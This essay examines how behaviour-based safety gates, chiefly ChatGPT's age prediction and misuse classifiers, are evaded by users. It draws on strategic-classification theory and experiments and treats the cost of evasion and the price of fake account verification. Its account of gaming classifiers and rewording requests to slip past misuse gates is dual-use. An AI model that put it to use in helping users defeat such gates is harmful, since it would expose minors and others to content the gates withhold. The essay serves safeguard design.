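# Designing safety gates that stay robust when users adapt to evade them

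## What a behaviour-based safety gate is

A safety gate is a rule that allows, restricts or refuses a feature, an answer or a whole AI model based on how a classifier judges the user or the request. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories. In a behaviour-based gate, it works from observations of how someone uses the product, such as when they are active, how old their account is and what subjects they bring up. Companies build these gates when they need to know something they cannot observe directly, usually how old a user is or what the user is trying to do. The observations, called signals, stand in for the missing fact.

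Because the gate judges signals instead of the fact itself, people who learn which signals count can change them without changing the fact. For example, a fifteen-year-old can make their account look like an adult's. Computer scientists study this problem as strategic classification, the theory of classifiers whose subjects respond to the rule by spending effort or money to change their features. The damage depends on how the gate is built, so it helps to follow one decision from start to finish.

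### One decision, from signals to appeal

OpenAI's ChatGPT has a gate of this kind for age, and OpenAI has publicly described most of its parts. It began rolling out to consumer accounts in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) names four signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day when its owner is usually active, patterns of use over time, and the user's stated age. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a user talks about. All of these signals except stated age are by-products of using ChatGPT. The prediction can overrule the stated age, so ChatGPT may treat an account as under 18 even though its owner gave an adult's date of birth at sign-up.

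The model uses the signals to produce a score, an estimate of how likely it is that the account belongs to a minor. A threshold then turns the score into a decision. In its two descriptions, OpenAI gives neither the weight of each signal nor the threshold. It does say that it defaults to what it calls a safer experience when it is not confident about someone's age or has incomplete information. This means it treats users as minors in doubtful cases.

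OpenAI told Axios that the system deliberately waits for several signals and can take up to two weeks to reach a prediction about a new account, as Fried reported in *Not safe for kids* (2026). During that time, the account gets added content protections by default, though weaker ones than accounts OpenAI has classed as under 18.

In January, accounts that the model placed under 18 got a set of content restrictions. Since August 18, 2026, they go into ChatGPT for Teens, as do the accounts of people who say they are 13 to 17, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The teen experience reduces exposure to graphic violence, risky viral challenges, sexual or violent roleplay and content that promotes extreme dieting. It also steers homework questions towards guided study and bars the chatbot from using romantic language or implying that it has feelings. Teenagers don't have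 to do anything to get it. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, told Engadget of users whom the company predicts to be under 18, "This becomes your default experience" (quoted in Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). Their accounts stay open, so the gate restricts access without refusing it.

Predictions also change as new signals come in, so an account that someone has used for months as an adult can move into the teen experience. The owner then gets an email and a prompt to verify their age.

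The appeal goes through Persona, an outside identity-verification company. Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a photograph of a government ID, or both. It deletes the images within seven days and sends OpenAI a date of birth or an age estimate, but never the ID or selfie. This is a step-up check, a stronger and more intrusive test used when the behavioural signals are unclear or the user disputes the result. Once a user has verified, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account, so later behaviour no longer affects the result.

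In January OpenAI promised that people wrongly placed in the under-18 experience would always have a fast and simple way out. According to its help page, however, the availability of verification varies by account, though adults can verify at any time if an updated prediction has moved them out of the adult version.

The more serious a decision's consequences, the better the appeal process has to be. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (2026) proposes a system for spotting minors from their conversations, and treats the result as a risk assessment, not proof of legal age. It recommends that nobody use such an output alone to trigger high-stakes automatic action, and that uncertain cases keep access to human review and a way to appeal. ChatGPT does move accounts automatically. A reasonable defence is that the move is reversible and fairly mild,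 but the strength of that defence depends on how well the process for reversing it works.

### Gates that judge purpose

A gate against misuse has the same parts, from signals to appeal, but its classifier has to judge what the user is trying to do. A nurse, a novelist, a worried parent and a poisoner could all use the same words to ask at what dose a common drug becomes dangerous.

A step-up check works for age because age is printed on a passport, is the same in every conversation, and crosses the relevant threshold once, on a known date. Misuse gates have no real counterpart to this check, because no document records a user's purpose and it can change between two messages. An identity check may establish that the person asking is a nurse, which is decent evidence about purpose but is still evidence about who they are. The nurse may also trigger the misuse gate again with the next question,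 whereas an adult who has verified their age is finished with the age gate.

OpenAI can watch an account for two weeks before it predicts an age, but a gate that withholds dangerous answers has to act before the answer goes out, often based on a single conversation. A determined user can also spread a project over several accounts so that no one account shows all of it.

### False passes, false blocks and base rates

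Every gate makes two kinds of mistake. A false pass is a user or request that the gate should have stopped but let through, such as a minor in the adult version of ChatGPT. A false block is the reverse, such as an adult in the teen version. A stricter threshold catches more minors but also blocks more adults. Only better signals or a better model can reduce both kinds of mistake at once.

The only public figure for false passes in ChatGPT's age prediction comes from The Wall Street Journal in March 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, the system at times classed roughly 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT has about 100 million under-18 users a week, so if that rate held across all of them, some 12 million minors would have been getting the adult version. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images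 or video* gives the same number as the rate "at one point", along with OpenAI's reply that its system performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be completely foolproof. OpenAI says it refines the system continuously, so the rate may have changed since, and neither outlet explains how the rate was measured.

No newer figure seems to have been published as of early December 2026. The August launch announcement and the help page give no error rate. OpenAI has begun adding under-18 evaluations to its system cards, the documents it publishes about its models, but these test how a model answers teenagers, not how often the gate recognises them.

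The only evidence of false blocks is user complaints. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that adults, some of them paying subscribers, were already being placed in teen mode when the January rollout began. The article suggests that new accounts, late-night habits and teen-relevant topics make this more likely. Many of the complainants objected less to the restrictions than to having to prove their age to remove them. "Great way to force people to upload selfies," one wrote on Reddit, and another promised to cancel and delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie. OpenAI had anticipated this objection when it first announced the plan. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* records that the company called the possible request for ID a "privacy compromise for adults" and judged it worthwhile.

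Complaints cannot establish an error rate. They also underreport minors who get the adult version, because those minors have no reason to complain, while adults stuck in teen mode do.

How many honest users a gate catches depends heavily on the base rate, meaning the share of all users or requests that it ought to stop. Suppose that a share *p* of accounts belongs to minors, that the gate wrongly passes a fraction *m* of those minors, and that it wrongly blocks a fraction *f* of adults. Then the share of blocked accounts that really belong to minors is

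*p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*].

For ChatGPT, *p* is very roughly a tenth, based on the March report's 100 million minors and a total of more than a billion weekly users in September. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, an evaluation by the Youth AI Safety Institute, the research arm of the American advocacy group Common Sense Media, cites OpenAI's claim for that total. For *m*, the table below uses the reported 12%. Nobody outside OpenAI knows *f*, so the table's 5% is invented. The stricter setting and the numbers for the misuse gate are also invented, except the 12%, which is carried over for comparison.

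| Per million accounts or requests | Should be stopped | False passes | False blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age gate (*m* = 12%, *f* = 5%) | 100,000 | 12,000 | 45,000 | 66% |
| Stricter age gate (*m* = 5%, *f* = 15%) | 100,000 | 5,000 | 135,000 | 41% |
| Misuse gate (*m* = 12%, *f* = 5%) | 100 | 12 | 49,995 | 0.2% |

With these numbers, a third of the people in teen mode are adults, even though the gate correctly classifies 95% of adults. Tightening the gate catches 7,000 more minors per million accounts, but 90,000 more adults then have to take a selfie or accept a restricted service. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which accuracy figures don't measure.

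The misuse gate looks much worse than the gate in the first row, although its classifier is equally accurate. The only difference is that one request in 10,000 is bad instead of one in ten, so almost everyone the gate stops is innocent. For at least half of its blocks to be correct, it could wrongly stop no more than about one honest request in 11,000. A misuse gate therefore has much less room to respond to evasion by becoming stricter.

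### Four reasons a gate fails

Whenever a minor ends up in the adult version of ChatGPT, it counts as a false pass, but the remedy depends on the cause.

Ordinary error is the plainest reason a gate can look evaded when it isn't. A candid user's signals can be misleading, and some classifiers are poor even when nobody is trying to fool them. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) asked three large language models that accept audio to estimate children's ages from speech, using two collections of recordings of children under 13. The models classed the children as over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of responses, and every model that answered put some 5- to 11-year-olds over 18. Every model also sometimes placed the same recording both under 13 and over 18. The children were being recorded for research and had no gate to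 evade. A product with error rates like these would look widely evaded on its first day, even if no user had tried to evade it.

Sometimes the check never happens. Partway through the study by Stewart and colleagues, the provider replaced one of the models with a successor that refused nearly every question about age and never gave an estimate. A company relying on that model would have had a gate that did not work, which is part of why the researchers want regulators and buyers to judge the whole pipeline and not the model alone. ChatGPT's two-week wait is partly an example, since a new user spends it without the full teen protections. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that test accounts registered to adults never switched to teen mode over many days. The check may not have run, or it may have run and given the wrong answer.

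Elsewhere the gap has been wider. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, sent transparency notices to four AI companion companies in October 2025. Character AI, whose users chat with invented characters, didn't introduce age checks for Australians until early 2026.

Evasion, or gaming, happens when users learn something about the signals and change them to get a better decision, while the fact in question stays the same. Engadget reported that OpenAI's council of outside advisers on wellbeing warned that minors would almost certainly find a way into the erotic mode the company was then planning. The 12% figure neither confirms nor refutes this expert forecast, because it includes both minors who deliberately misled the model and those it misclassified without any such effort. Separating the two groups requires comparing results over time, or between people who know the rule and people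 who don't. Even a rising rate of false passes is weak evidence of evasion on its own, because the mix of users may have changed or the company may have shipped a worse model.

A user's signals can change for reasons other than evasion. For example, an adult who starts working nights or goes back to school will produce different signals.

Finally, users can leave for another service. When a company tightens its checks, or pulls out of a country as one of the four in the eSafety inquiry did, some users will presumably look for a substitute. The gate may then seem to improve because the people most eager to get past it have gone, while the harm it was meant to prevent continues elsewhere. Honest users leave too, as the Reddit complaint about selfies suggests.

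Only evasion makes a gate less accurate through users' adaptation. Ordinary error requires a better classifier, and a missing check has to be switched on. Users who leave are also reacting to the gate, but their departure doesn't change the link between signal and fact for those who stay. Evasion weakens that link, so a classifier that was accurate in testing becomes less accurate because the company deployed it.

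People who evade a gate vary greatly in how hard they try. Casual evaders take an easy way round if they see one and give up at the first real inconvenience. The standard example is a teenager who misstates a birth year at sign-up and never thinks about it again. Motivated evaders want something in particular, and will put in time, compare notes with others and accept a less convenient product to get it. Organised evaders, who may be criminal groups or businesses selling access, treat evasion as work. They can spread the effort of learning the rule over many accounts or customers, so an obstacle that defeats an individual may hardly slow them down.

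The boundaries between these groups are blurry, and the division is more a way of thinking about users than a measured fact. But it affects how well a gate's error rate reflects its effectiveness. Most minors who want the adult version of a chatbot are probably casual evaders, with a motivated minority, so a gate that stops most of the casual ones achieves much of its purpose. With misuse, a few organised users could account for most of the serious harm, yet they would barely affect a false-pass rate averaged over millions of requests.

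## How users respond to a rule they know

The damage that evasion does depends on how users behave once they understand the gate. The standard way to predict this, which comes from economics, assumes that users know the rule exactly, know what they would give up to make each change to their signals, and make whichever change leaves them best off. Few fifteen-year-olds behave like this, but the assumption is still useful because it lets a designer calculate the error rate that gaming would produce, and relaxing it piece by piece shows which parts of the prediction to trust.

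### Spam filters came first

Researchers first worked on the problem for email, where spammers rewrite their messages to get past filters. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary who incurs a penalty for each feature of a message he changes. The adversary looks for the changes with the smallest total penalty that will get the message delivered. If that penalty exceeds the value of delivery, he leaves the message unchanged.

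In a test on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages, an ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the same filter missed all 481. A filter designed to counter that spammer missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. This result somewhat overstates the defence's strength, since the new filter was designed with exact knowledge of the spammer's strategy, while the spammer was still trying to evade the old filter. When both sides kept adapting, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels.

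Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, model filtering as what economists call a Stackelberg game, in which the designer commits to a filter and the sender sees it and responds. They also tested their filters on mail from real spammers, training on a few hundred old messages from each of four collections and testing on later mail. Two versions of their filter beat ordinary ones in the three collections that covered several years. In the fourth, which covered only a few months, most methods did about equally well. Adaptation by spammers would produce this pattern, but email also changes over the years for reasons unrelated to filters.

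### Best response

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) turned the spam game into a general theory that also covers people. Its first example is a school that wants to admit promising pupils and knows that children from homes with many books tend to do well. If the school counts books, parents can buy many and leave them unread, which makes the count a much weaker sign of a child's promise.

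In the model, *x* stands for a user's real signals and *h*(*x*) for the correct decision, which is +1 if the user should pass and −1 if not. The designer publishes a rule *f*, which also gives +1 or −1. A user who has seen the rule can present different signals, *y*, at a cost of *c*(*x*, *y*). The best response is the choice of *y* with the highest benefit after subtracting the cost:

Δ(*x*) = argmax<sub>*y*</sub> [*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*)].

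A user gains 2 by going from failing (−1) to passing (+1). A user who would otherwise fail therefore finds the passing signals that take the least effort to adopt, and adopts them if that effort is less than 2. All other users keep their current signals, including those who already pass.

The designer wants the rule that makes the most correct decisions after users have responded, which means choosing *f* to maximise

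Pr[*h*(*x*) = *f*(Δ(*x*))].

The left side of the equation inside the brackets uses the person's original signals, and the right side uses the altered ones. Ordinary machine learning assumes the two are the same, so a rule that fits last year's data perfectly can be a bad rule to publish.

### One threshold, before and after

Suppose an age gate combines its signals into a single "looks adult" score and passes everyone who scores above 1. Minors' scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and adults' scores are normally distributed with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. Before anyone reacts to the rule, the gate passes about 16% of minors and rejects about 16% of adults.

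Suppose users can now see the threshold. Passing is worth 1 to each of them, and changing a score takes effort worth 1 per unit. (Hardt and colleagues use a gain of 2, but this only changes the units.) A minor who scores 0.4 can reach the threshold with 0.6 of effort, for a net gain of 0.4. A minor who scores −0.3 would need 1.3, which is more than passing is worth, and so doesn't try. Every minor who scores above 0 now passes. That is half of all minors, so false passes rise from 16% to 50%, even though the classifier and the users' ages haven't changed.

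The designer can undo this by raising the threshold. With the threshold at *t*, everyone who scores above *t* − 1 passes, so the share of minors who pass is 1 − Φ(*t* − 1), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*. Setting *t* = 2 brings false passes back to 16%, but adults who score between 1 and 2 must now change their signals to pass. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, identify this burden as the drawback of this kind of defence.

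The correction works because the designer knows how much users are willing to change to pass. This amount, which can be called a user's reach, is the value of passing divided by the cost of each unit of change. In the example, it is 1.

A company can change its users' reach without changing the classifier. Suppose it launches an adult-only feature, like the erotic mode OpenAI was planning in early 2026, and passing becomes worth twice as much to minors. Their reach is now 2, and half of them get past the higher threshold too. In this model, what the company lets adults do in the product therefore affects how accurate the age gate is.

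### When the best rule is easy to find

A real gate has many signals, and the designer has to decide how to combine them as well as where to put the threshold. Hardt and colleagues show that this is manageable when costs are separable, meaning that

*c*(*x*, *y*) = max{0, *c*₂(*y*) − *c*₁(*x*)}.

In the simplest case, *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the same function, which assigns a cost to every possible set of signals. Moving from one set to another then costs the difference between them, or nothing if the new set is cheaper. For example, a family with 50 books that wants to look like a family with 100 pays for 50 more books.

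For separable costs, an efficient algorithm can learn from labelled examples and come as close as the designer likes to the best achievable accuracy. The proof relies on the fact that, if every set of signals has a cost, who gets in depends only on the lowest-cost set that the gate accepts. Two gates with the same lowest-cost set admit the same people, even if their other requirements differ. The designer therefore loses nothing by ranking users by cost and choosing a single cut-off. The algorithm tries the cut-offs that the sample suggests, works out who would get in after users respond, and keeps the cut-off with the fewest mistakes. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) gives the same explanation in geometric terms, showing that separable costs reduce a problem with many features to very few dimensions.

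When changing each signal takes a fixed amount of effort per unit, the best rule weights signals by how hard they are to change, regardless of how well they predicted the truth before users adapted. A signal that takes no effort to change gets no weight. Stated age takes almost none, yet OpenAI still uses it, which makes sense only if many teenagers give their real date of birth when they could easily give another. If the signals that are hard to change predict age poorly, even the best achievable gate will be poor, and the theorem guarantees only that the designer can find it.

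### When it is hard

In many realistic settings, no single scale captures how hard each pattern of use is to imitate, because the difficulty may depend on the pattern a person starts from. Hardt and colleagues allow for some of this by letting the cost function be the minimum of *k* separable cost functions, as if users could choose the easiest of *k* routes. Their algorithm still works, but its running time grows exponentially with *k*.

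Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient algorithm can always get within a small margin of the best rule for general costs, even if it knows the correct decision for every user. This holds even when costs behave like ordinary distances, so that a change costs the same in both directions and a detour never lowers the total. Accepting one set of signals also admits everyone who finds it worthwhile to switch to those signals, whether or not they deserve to pass. The groups admitted by different sets of signals overlap, so the designer's choices constrain each other like the clauses of a logic puzzle, and the proof encodes such a puzzle as a gate.

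A designer might settle for improving the rule one decision at a time until no single change helps. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that reaching even this point can be as hard as a well-known problem with no known fast general method.

Both results concern the worst case, and a company needs only a decent gate, not an optimal one. But the results do mean there is no general assurance that steady patching will produce a good rule in reasonable time.

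### The spam experiment

Hardt and colleagues tested their algorithm on 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian social network for recommending places. They used 15 features and roughly estimated how much a spammer would lose by changing each one. A spammer advertising a website would lose most of a message's value by removing the link, but little by making the text longer. They compared their classifier with a linear support vector machine, a standard method that draws a straight boundary between two groups and does not account for gaming.

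To keep the comparison fair, they trained their classifier on one set of costs and had the simulated spammers respond according to another. Their classifier still did better than the standard one, even when there was little gaming and the assumed costs were substantially wrong. Blending the two classifiers often worked better still.

The experiment used real messages and labels but simulated the gaming with a formula. It therefore supports only the claim that a rough guess about spammers' costs works better than ignoring them, if spammers respond more or less as they do in the theory. Brückner and Scheffer's tests on later mail are better evidence of what spammers actually do.

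The experiment's treatment of cost also suits gates against misuse. Someone who rewords a dangerous request to get it past a classifier may spend no money and little time, but the answer may become less useful as the request moves further from what they wanted to know.

### Known rules and known costs

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) says that a key assumption throughout this literature is that the public knows the exact rule. ChatGPT's age gate only partly meets this assumption, because OpenAI names the signals it uses but does not disclose their weights or the threshold. How much that secrecy helps depends on what users can learn about the undisclosed parts, which needs separate evidence.

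The assumption about how hard users find evasion is even less realistic. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) points out that earlier models assumed evasion was equally hard for every user and that the designer knew how hard it was. Neither is true for any AI company. Stating a false age takes a few seconds, making an account older means waiting, and using a chatbot at different times of day bothers some people more than others. The value of passing the gate varies just as much. Some teenagers will hardly notice the restrictions on their accounts, and a few may enjoy the effort of beating the gate for its own sake.

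A designer who knows the average reach can still underestimate how many minors will pass, because some evade more than others. With the same threshold of 2, if half of all minors never evade and the other half have a reach of 2, the average reach is still 1. But 2% of the first group and 50% of the second pass, so the overall rate is 26% instead of the 16% the designer expected. The extra false passes all come from the motivated evaders.

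*Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* offers a way to avoid this problem. The designer starts without knowing how hard it is for users to adapt to the rule, allows this to differ between users, and improves the rule over many rounds by watching how they respond. A chatbot company can do this more easily than a school that admits pupils once a year, because the company can update its gate at any time.

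For some kinds of misuse, though, a single bad round could be unacceptable. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023) study a designer who has only one chance to choose a rule in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*. They prove that for a broad class of costs, even a small error in estimating them can in the worst case leave the classifier with only trivial accuracy. They propose choosing the rule whose worst result over a range of plausible costs is least bad.

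This result is compatible with the spam experiment, where the classifier tolerated large errors, because Hardt and colleagues used random errors on one dataset, while Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld looked for the most damaging error possible. A classifier can probably tolerate ordinary mistakes about costs, but a designer who has only one chance shouldn't count on it.

### Rules that are not straight lines

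Most of the theory concerns linear rules, which multiply each signal by a fixed weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* (Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld, 2025) explains why these rules are convenient. If the effort of changing one's signals is measured by straight-line distance, every user who responds to a linear rule moves in the same direction, which in effect shifts the boundary by a fixed amount. The designer can shift it back without losing accuracy, as in the earlier example where the threshold moved from 1 to 2.

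Modern classifiers, especially those that read conversations, usually have curved boundaries, and there the repair can fail. Take a gate with two signals that accepts only users inside a circle of radius *r*. Anyone within a distance α of the circle, where α is their reach, can step inside. The gate in effect accepts a circle of radius *r* + α, and however small the designer draws the original, the effective circle always has a radius of more than α. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld prove a general version. Where the edge of the accepted region bulges outward with curvature κ (1/*r* for a circle), users' responses turn it into an edge with curvature

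κ / (1 + ακ),

which can never exceed 1/α. Sharp corners become round, and the gate cannot single out a small group of people for acceptance.

A small rejected area, by contrast, stops nobody who wants to pass if everyone inside it finds it worth the effort to move out. A company runs this risk when it answers each new kind of misuse with a narrow block around the examples it has seen. Unless changing the request takes a lot of effort, the block will mostly catch people who aren't trying to get around it, including some honest users.

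Neural networks are appealing largely because they are universal approximators, meaning that a large enough network can match practically any pattern. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld show that no class of classifiers keeps this property once users respond. They construct cases in which a classifier would be perfect if users didn't respond, but once they do, no rule does better than giving everyone the more common label. In their experiments on artificial data, the highest accuracy any rule could reach fell as the two groups became more mixed and as users became able to change their features more. The best curved rule still beat the best straight one, so the results don't favour going back to linear classifiers, but they do give reason not to expect a bigger model to solve the problem. The highest accuracy a real age gate could reach depends on how much the behaviour of older teenagers and young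 adults overlaps, which can't be determined from artificial data.

Curved rules also make users' behaviour harder to predict. Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026), in *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*, note that in general nobody can calculate the best response to such a rule exactly. They approximate it by searching for the easiest change that gets a user accepted, and train the classifier against users who respond that way. This improved accuracy on several common datasets when users gamed the classifier.

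They also work out that if an imperfect search flags only cases that a perfectly rational user would also game, the number it finds is a minimum for the true number. A company that tests its own gate this way can show that the gate is at least that weak, but finding few cases doesn't show that the gate is strong.

Geary and colleagues add that researchers have relaxed the other assumptions, such as a known rule or known costs, only for linear classifiers. A gate in an AI product is likely to violate several of these assumptions at once, and the theory offers few results for that case.

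### Users who are not rational

People won't find the exact best response to a rule if even a computer can only approximate it. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) models users who misjudge how much each feature counts. Some stop short of the threshold, some go well past it, some give up when they could have succeeded, and some make an effort when they would have passed anyway. In the paper's experiments, participants underestimated the most important feature and overestimated the least important one. The bias grew when the rule had more features or when the weights were very uneven, and a behavioural age gate may well have both.

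Ebrahimi and colleagues show that users who misjudge a rule can leave its designer worse off than perfectly rational users would. This happens when many of the people who deserve to pass fall short, while many of those who don't deserve to pass overshoot and get in.

Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, model users more systematically with prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make decisions under uncertainty. The users in their model feel losses more strongly than gains, judge outcomes against a personal reference point, and overrate small chances. A gate designed for rational users may therefore over-defend, blocking honest users because it has become stricter to counter evasion that doesn't happen. It may also under-defend, because people who overrate their chances or dread rejection change their signals more than a rational user would.

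By default, Lv and colleagues make losses weigh 2.25 times as much as gains. In the threshold example, if minors gave that much weight to what they lose by changing their signals, and were otherwise rational, their reach would shrink from 1 to about 0.44. At the original threshold of 1, false passes would rise to 29% instead of 50%. At the corrected threshold of 2, they would be 6%, below the designer's target of 16%, and the gate would turn away more adults than necessary.

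Lv and colleagues found on six datasets that a classifier trained to expect rational users lost 5 to 9 percentage points of accuracy when users were biased. Their own classifier, trained to expect biased users, was 9 to 13 points more accurate than the first on those users. When users were rational, the two were within about 3 points of each other.

The biased users in these experiments were simulated using the same psychology that the winning classifier was trained to expect, which gave it an advantage. The results are good evidence that a wrong model of behaviour makes a classifier perform much worse, but they don't establish that prospect theory is the right model for people dealing with a gate. A company would have to find that out from its own users.

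People may also get help from language models. In *How Strategic Agents Respond*, Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025) simulated 1,000 people in each of five situations, such as applying for a loan or a job. They had three OpenAI models advise these people on where to put their effort, without giving the models the decision rule. On average, following the advice raised people's scores about as much as the theory of best response predicted, and in two situations GPT-5's advice raised them more.

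It was always possible to score higher than the theoretical users, because they relied on a simplified picture of the rule and held back when effort outweighed the gain. The situations were also easy to advise on. Everyone knows that lenders care about income, and in the law school example the only way to improve was to get better grades and test scores, which is not really evasion. An age gate's signals are less obvious, and a chatbot may decline to help someone get around them. Still, the study weakens the assumption that ordinary users will always respond much less effectively than the theory predicts.

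The assumption that users are rational fits some users of an AI product better than others. It fits casual evaders badly because they give up easily, and a gate designed as if they were all calculating would be too strict. It fits motivated evaders better, especially if they take advice, and organised evaders best.

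## What evasion costs and who pays when the gate is tightened

How far users will go to get past a gate depends on how much they want to pass and on the manipulation cost, which is whatever they give up to change a signal. A designer can estimate this cost and sometimes raise it by choosing different signals. But honest users face many of the same costs, so a gate that is hard to evade can also be hard for them to pass, even when they should.

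To evade a gate, a user may have to buy a phone number that can receive a verification text. Keeping adult hours takes repeated effort for as long as the gate counts activity times, and getting an old account can require a wait that the user can't shorten. Evasion can also mean giving up what the user came for. A fifteen-year-old who wants help with school algebra can't get it without mentioning the topic.

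To compare such different costs, a designer needs a common unit. The most direct way to get one is to pay people to change their behaviour and measure how much they change it for a given payment.

### Paying people to game a rule

Many lenders in Kenya decide how much credit to offer by analysing how applicants use their phones. They already know about evasion, and one lost $30,000 in a day to a fraudster who had spent months working out its rule. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) could not legally make loans to research subjects, so for *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* they built an app there that resembled a lending app and paid people according to how they used their phones. They later renamed the paper *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025) and revised its estimates.

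The researchers recruited 1,557 adults in Nairobi who owned smartphones. An app recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use, such as calls, texts, battery level and location. In some weeks participants had no task, so the researchers could observe their normal behaviour. In other weeks the app offered a randomly chosen payment for one behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The researchers had also asked focus groups for the most effective ways to change each behaviour and discussed these with participants, so that they would respond more like experienced users.

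Björkegren and colleagues assume that changing a behaviour by an amount *d* costs a person

½*cd*²,

so each further unit is harder than the one before. If a rule pays *b* per unit, people keep going until the next unit costs as much as it pays, which happens at *d* = *b*/*c*. A small response to a large payment therefore means a high *c*.

| Behaviour, per week | Estimated *c* (cents) | Cost of ten more |
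|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 2 cents |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 2 cents |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 24 cents |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 56 cents |
| Calls with people outside the contact list | 1.93 | 97 cents |

Calls cost far more to change than texts, and calls received cost more to change than calls made, presumably because somebody else has to place them. Simple counts were easier to change than patterns, such as how much a person's texting varies from day to day. The highest cost in the full list, which Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) give in an online appendix, is for the share of time spent within half a kilometre of the research centre, with a *c* in the hundreds of billions. The figure is that high because participants hardly responded and the estimation method pushes costs upwards when the data are weak, so it isn't a realistic price.

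Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th. Participants who described themselves as good with technology had an advantage of only 9%, so a designer could not have picked out the best evaders by asking about their skills. People differed most on the behaviours that were easiest to change on average.

### Building the costs into the rule

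In the last stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it classified them as having a certain characteristic, such as a high income. For some participants it used a standard rule, which picked the features that best predicted the characteristic in normal weeks. For others it used a rule that also accounted for the estimated costs. Some participants saw the formula and a calculator for working out their payment, while others saw only which characteristic the app was predicting.

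The income rules show how the two approaches differ. The standard rule deducted about 0.4 cents per text sent, because high earners sent fewer texts. People can easily change how many texts they send, so the other rule cut the deduction to about 0.1 cents. It also replaced texts received with evening texts, which were somewhat harder to change, and kept most of the weight on calls made.

The researchers measured how far each payment was from the correct amount for the person's real characteristic. They then averaged the typical errors over all the characteristics they tested.

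| | Standard rule | Rule that allows for gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Normal behaviour, no reward for changing it | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward offered, formula secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward offered, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule made its error 23% larger. When the researchers instead disclosed the rule meant to resist gaming, its error was only 9.3% above that of the secret standard rule. When nobody was gaming, its error was 8 cents higher than the standard rule's. With both rules disclosed, the difference between them was statistically significant across all characteristics together, but not for income alone.

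Participants who couldn't see the formula tended to guess wrong. About 61% of their estimated changes went in the direction that lowered their payment. Among those who saw it, about 75% of the estimated changes went in the direction that raised it.

Björkegren and colleagues believe theirs is the first field test of a rule built this way, and it is much better evidence than a simulation. But phone use explained only about 3% of the differences in income or intelligence, so even the best rule was a poor guide. Each rule used at most three features, far fewer than a gate that reads conversations would use. The researchers also preferred characteristics for which the two rules differed substantially. They acknowledge in the appendix that these may be unusually sensitive to gaming, so the average gain for a rule chosen at random could be smaller.

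An AI company can hardly pay children to get into the adult version of its chatbot to measure the costs of evasion, but it may be able to use guesses instead. The researchers asked 171 people, including academics and online survey workers, how much Kenyans would change each behaviour for money. The answers matched the measured costs only loosely, with a correlation of 0.30. In simulations, a rule for income based on these guesses still achieved about four-fifths of the improvement achieved with the measured costs. For intelligence, the guesses made practically no difference. The income result fits the spam experiment by Hardt and colleagues, in which rough cost estimates were better than none.

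### The price of a verified account

The effort needed to produce a signal matters less when someone sells it ready-made. Many online services text a code to a phone number before opening an account, and a thriving market lets users pay someone else to receive the code. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of these verifications in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms.

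The University of Cambridge, which launched the index, reports that verifying a fake account is almost as cheap in the US and the UK as in Russia. In the year to July 2025, the average price was 26 cents in the US, 10 cents in the UK and 8 cents in Russia. It was $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and photo ID rules apply. Prices vary less between platforms than between countries. Bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?* gives averages of 8 cents for Facebook, 10 cents for Instagram and 12 cents for Amazon. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts cost more, and their prices appear to rise before national elections, presumably because demand rises.

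Jon Roozenbeek, a co-author of the *Science* paper, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs are "absolutely trivial". That is true for a single account, even in Japan. An organised evader who needs 1,000 accounts would pay about $100 at the British price and $4,930 at the Japanese one, and the higher figure might make some schemes unprofitable. Much of that difference comes from SIM card rules, which AI companies don't control.

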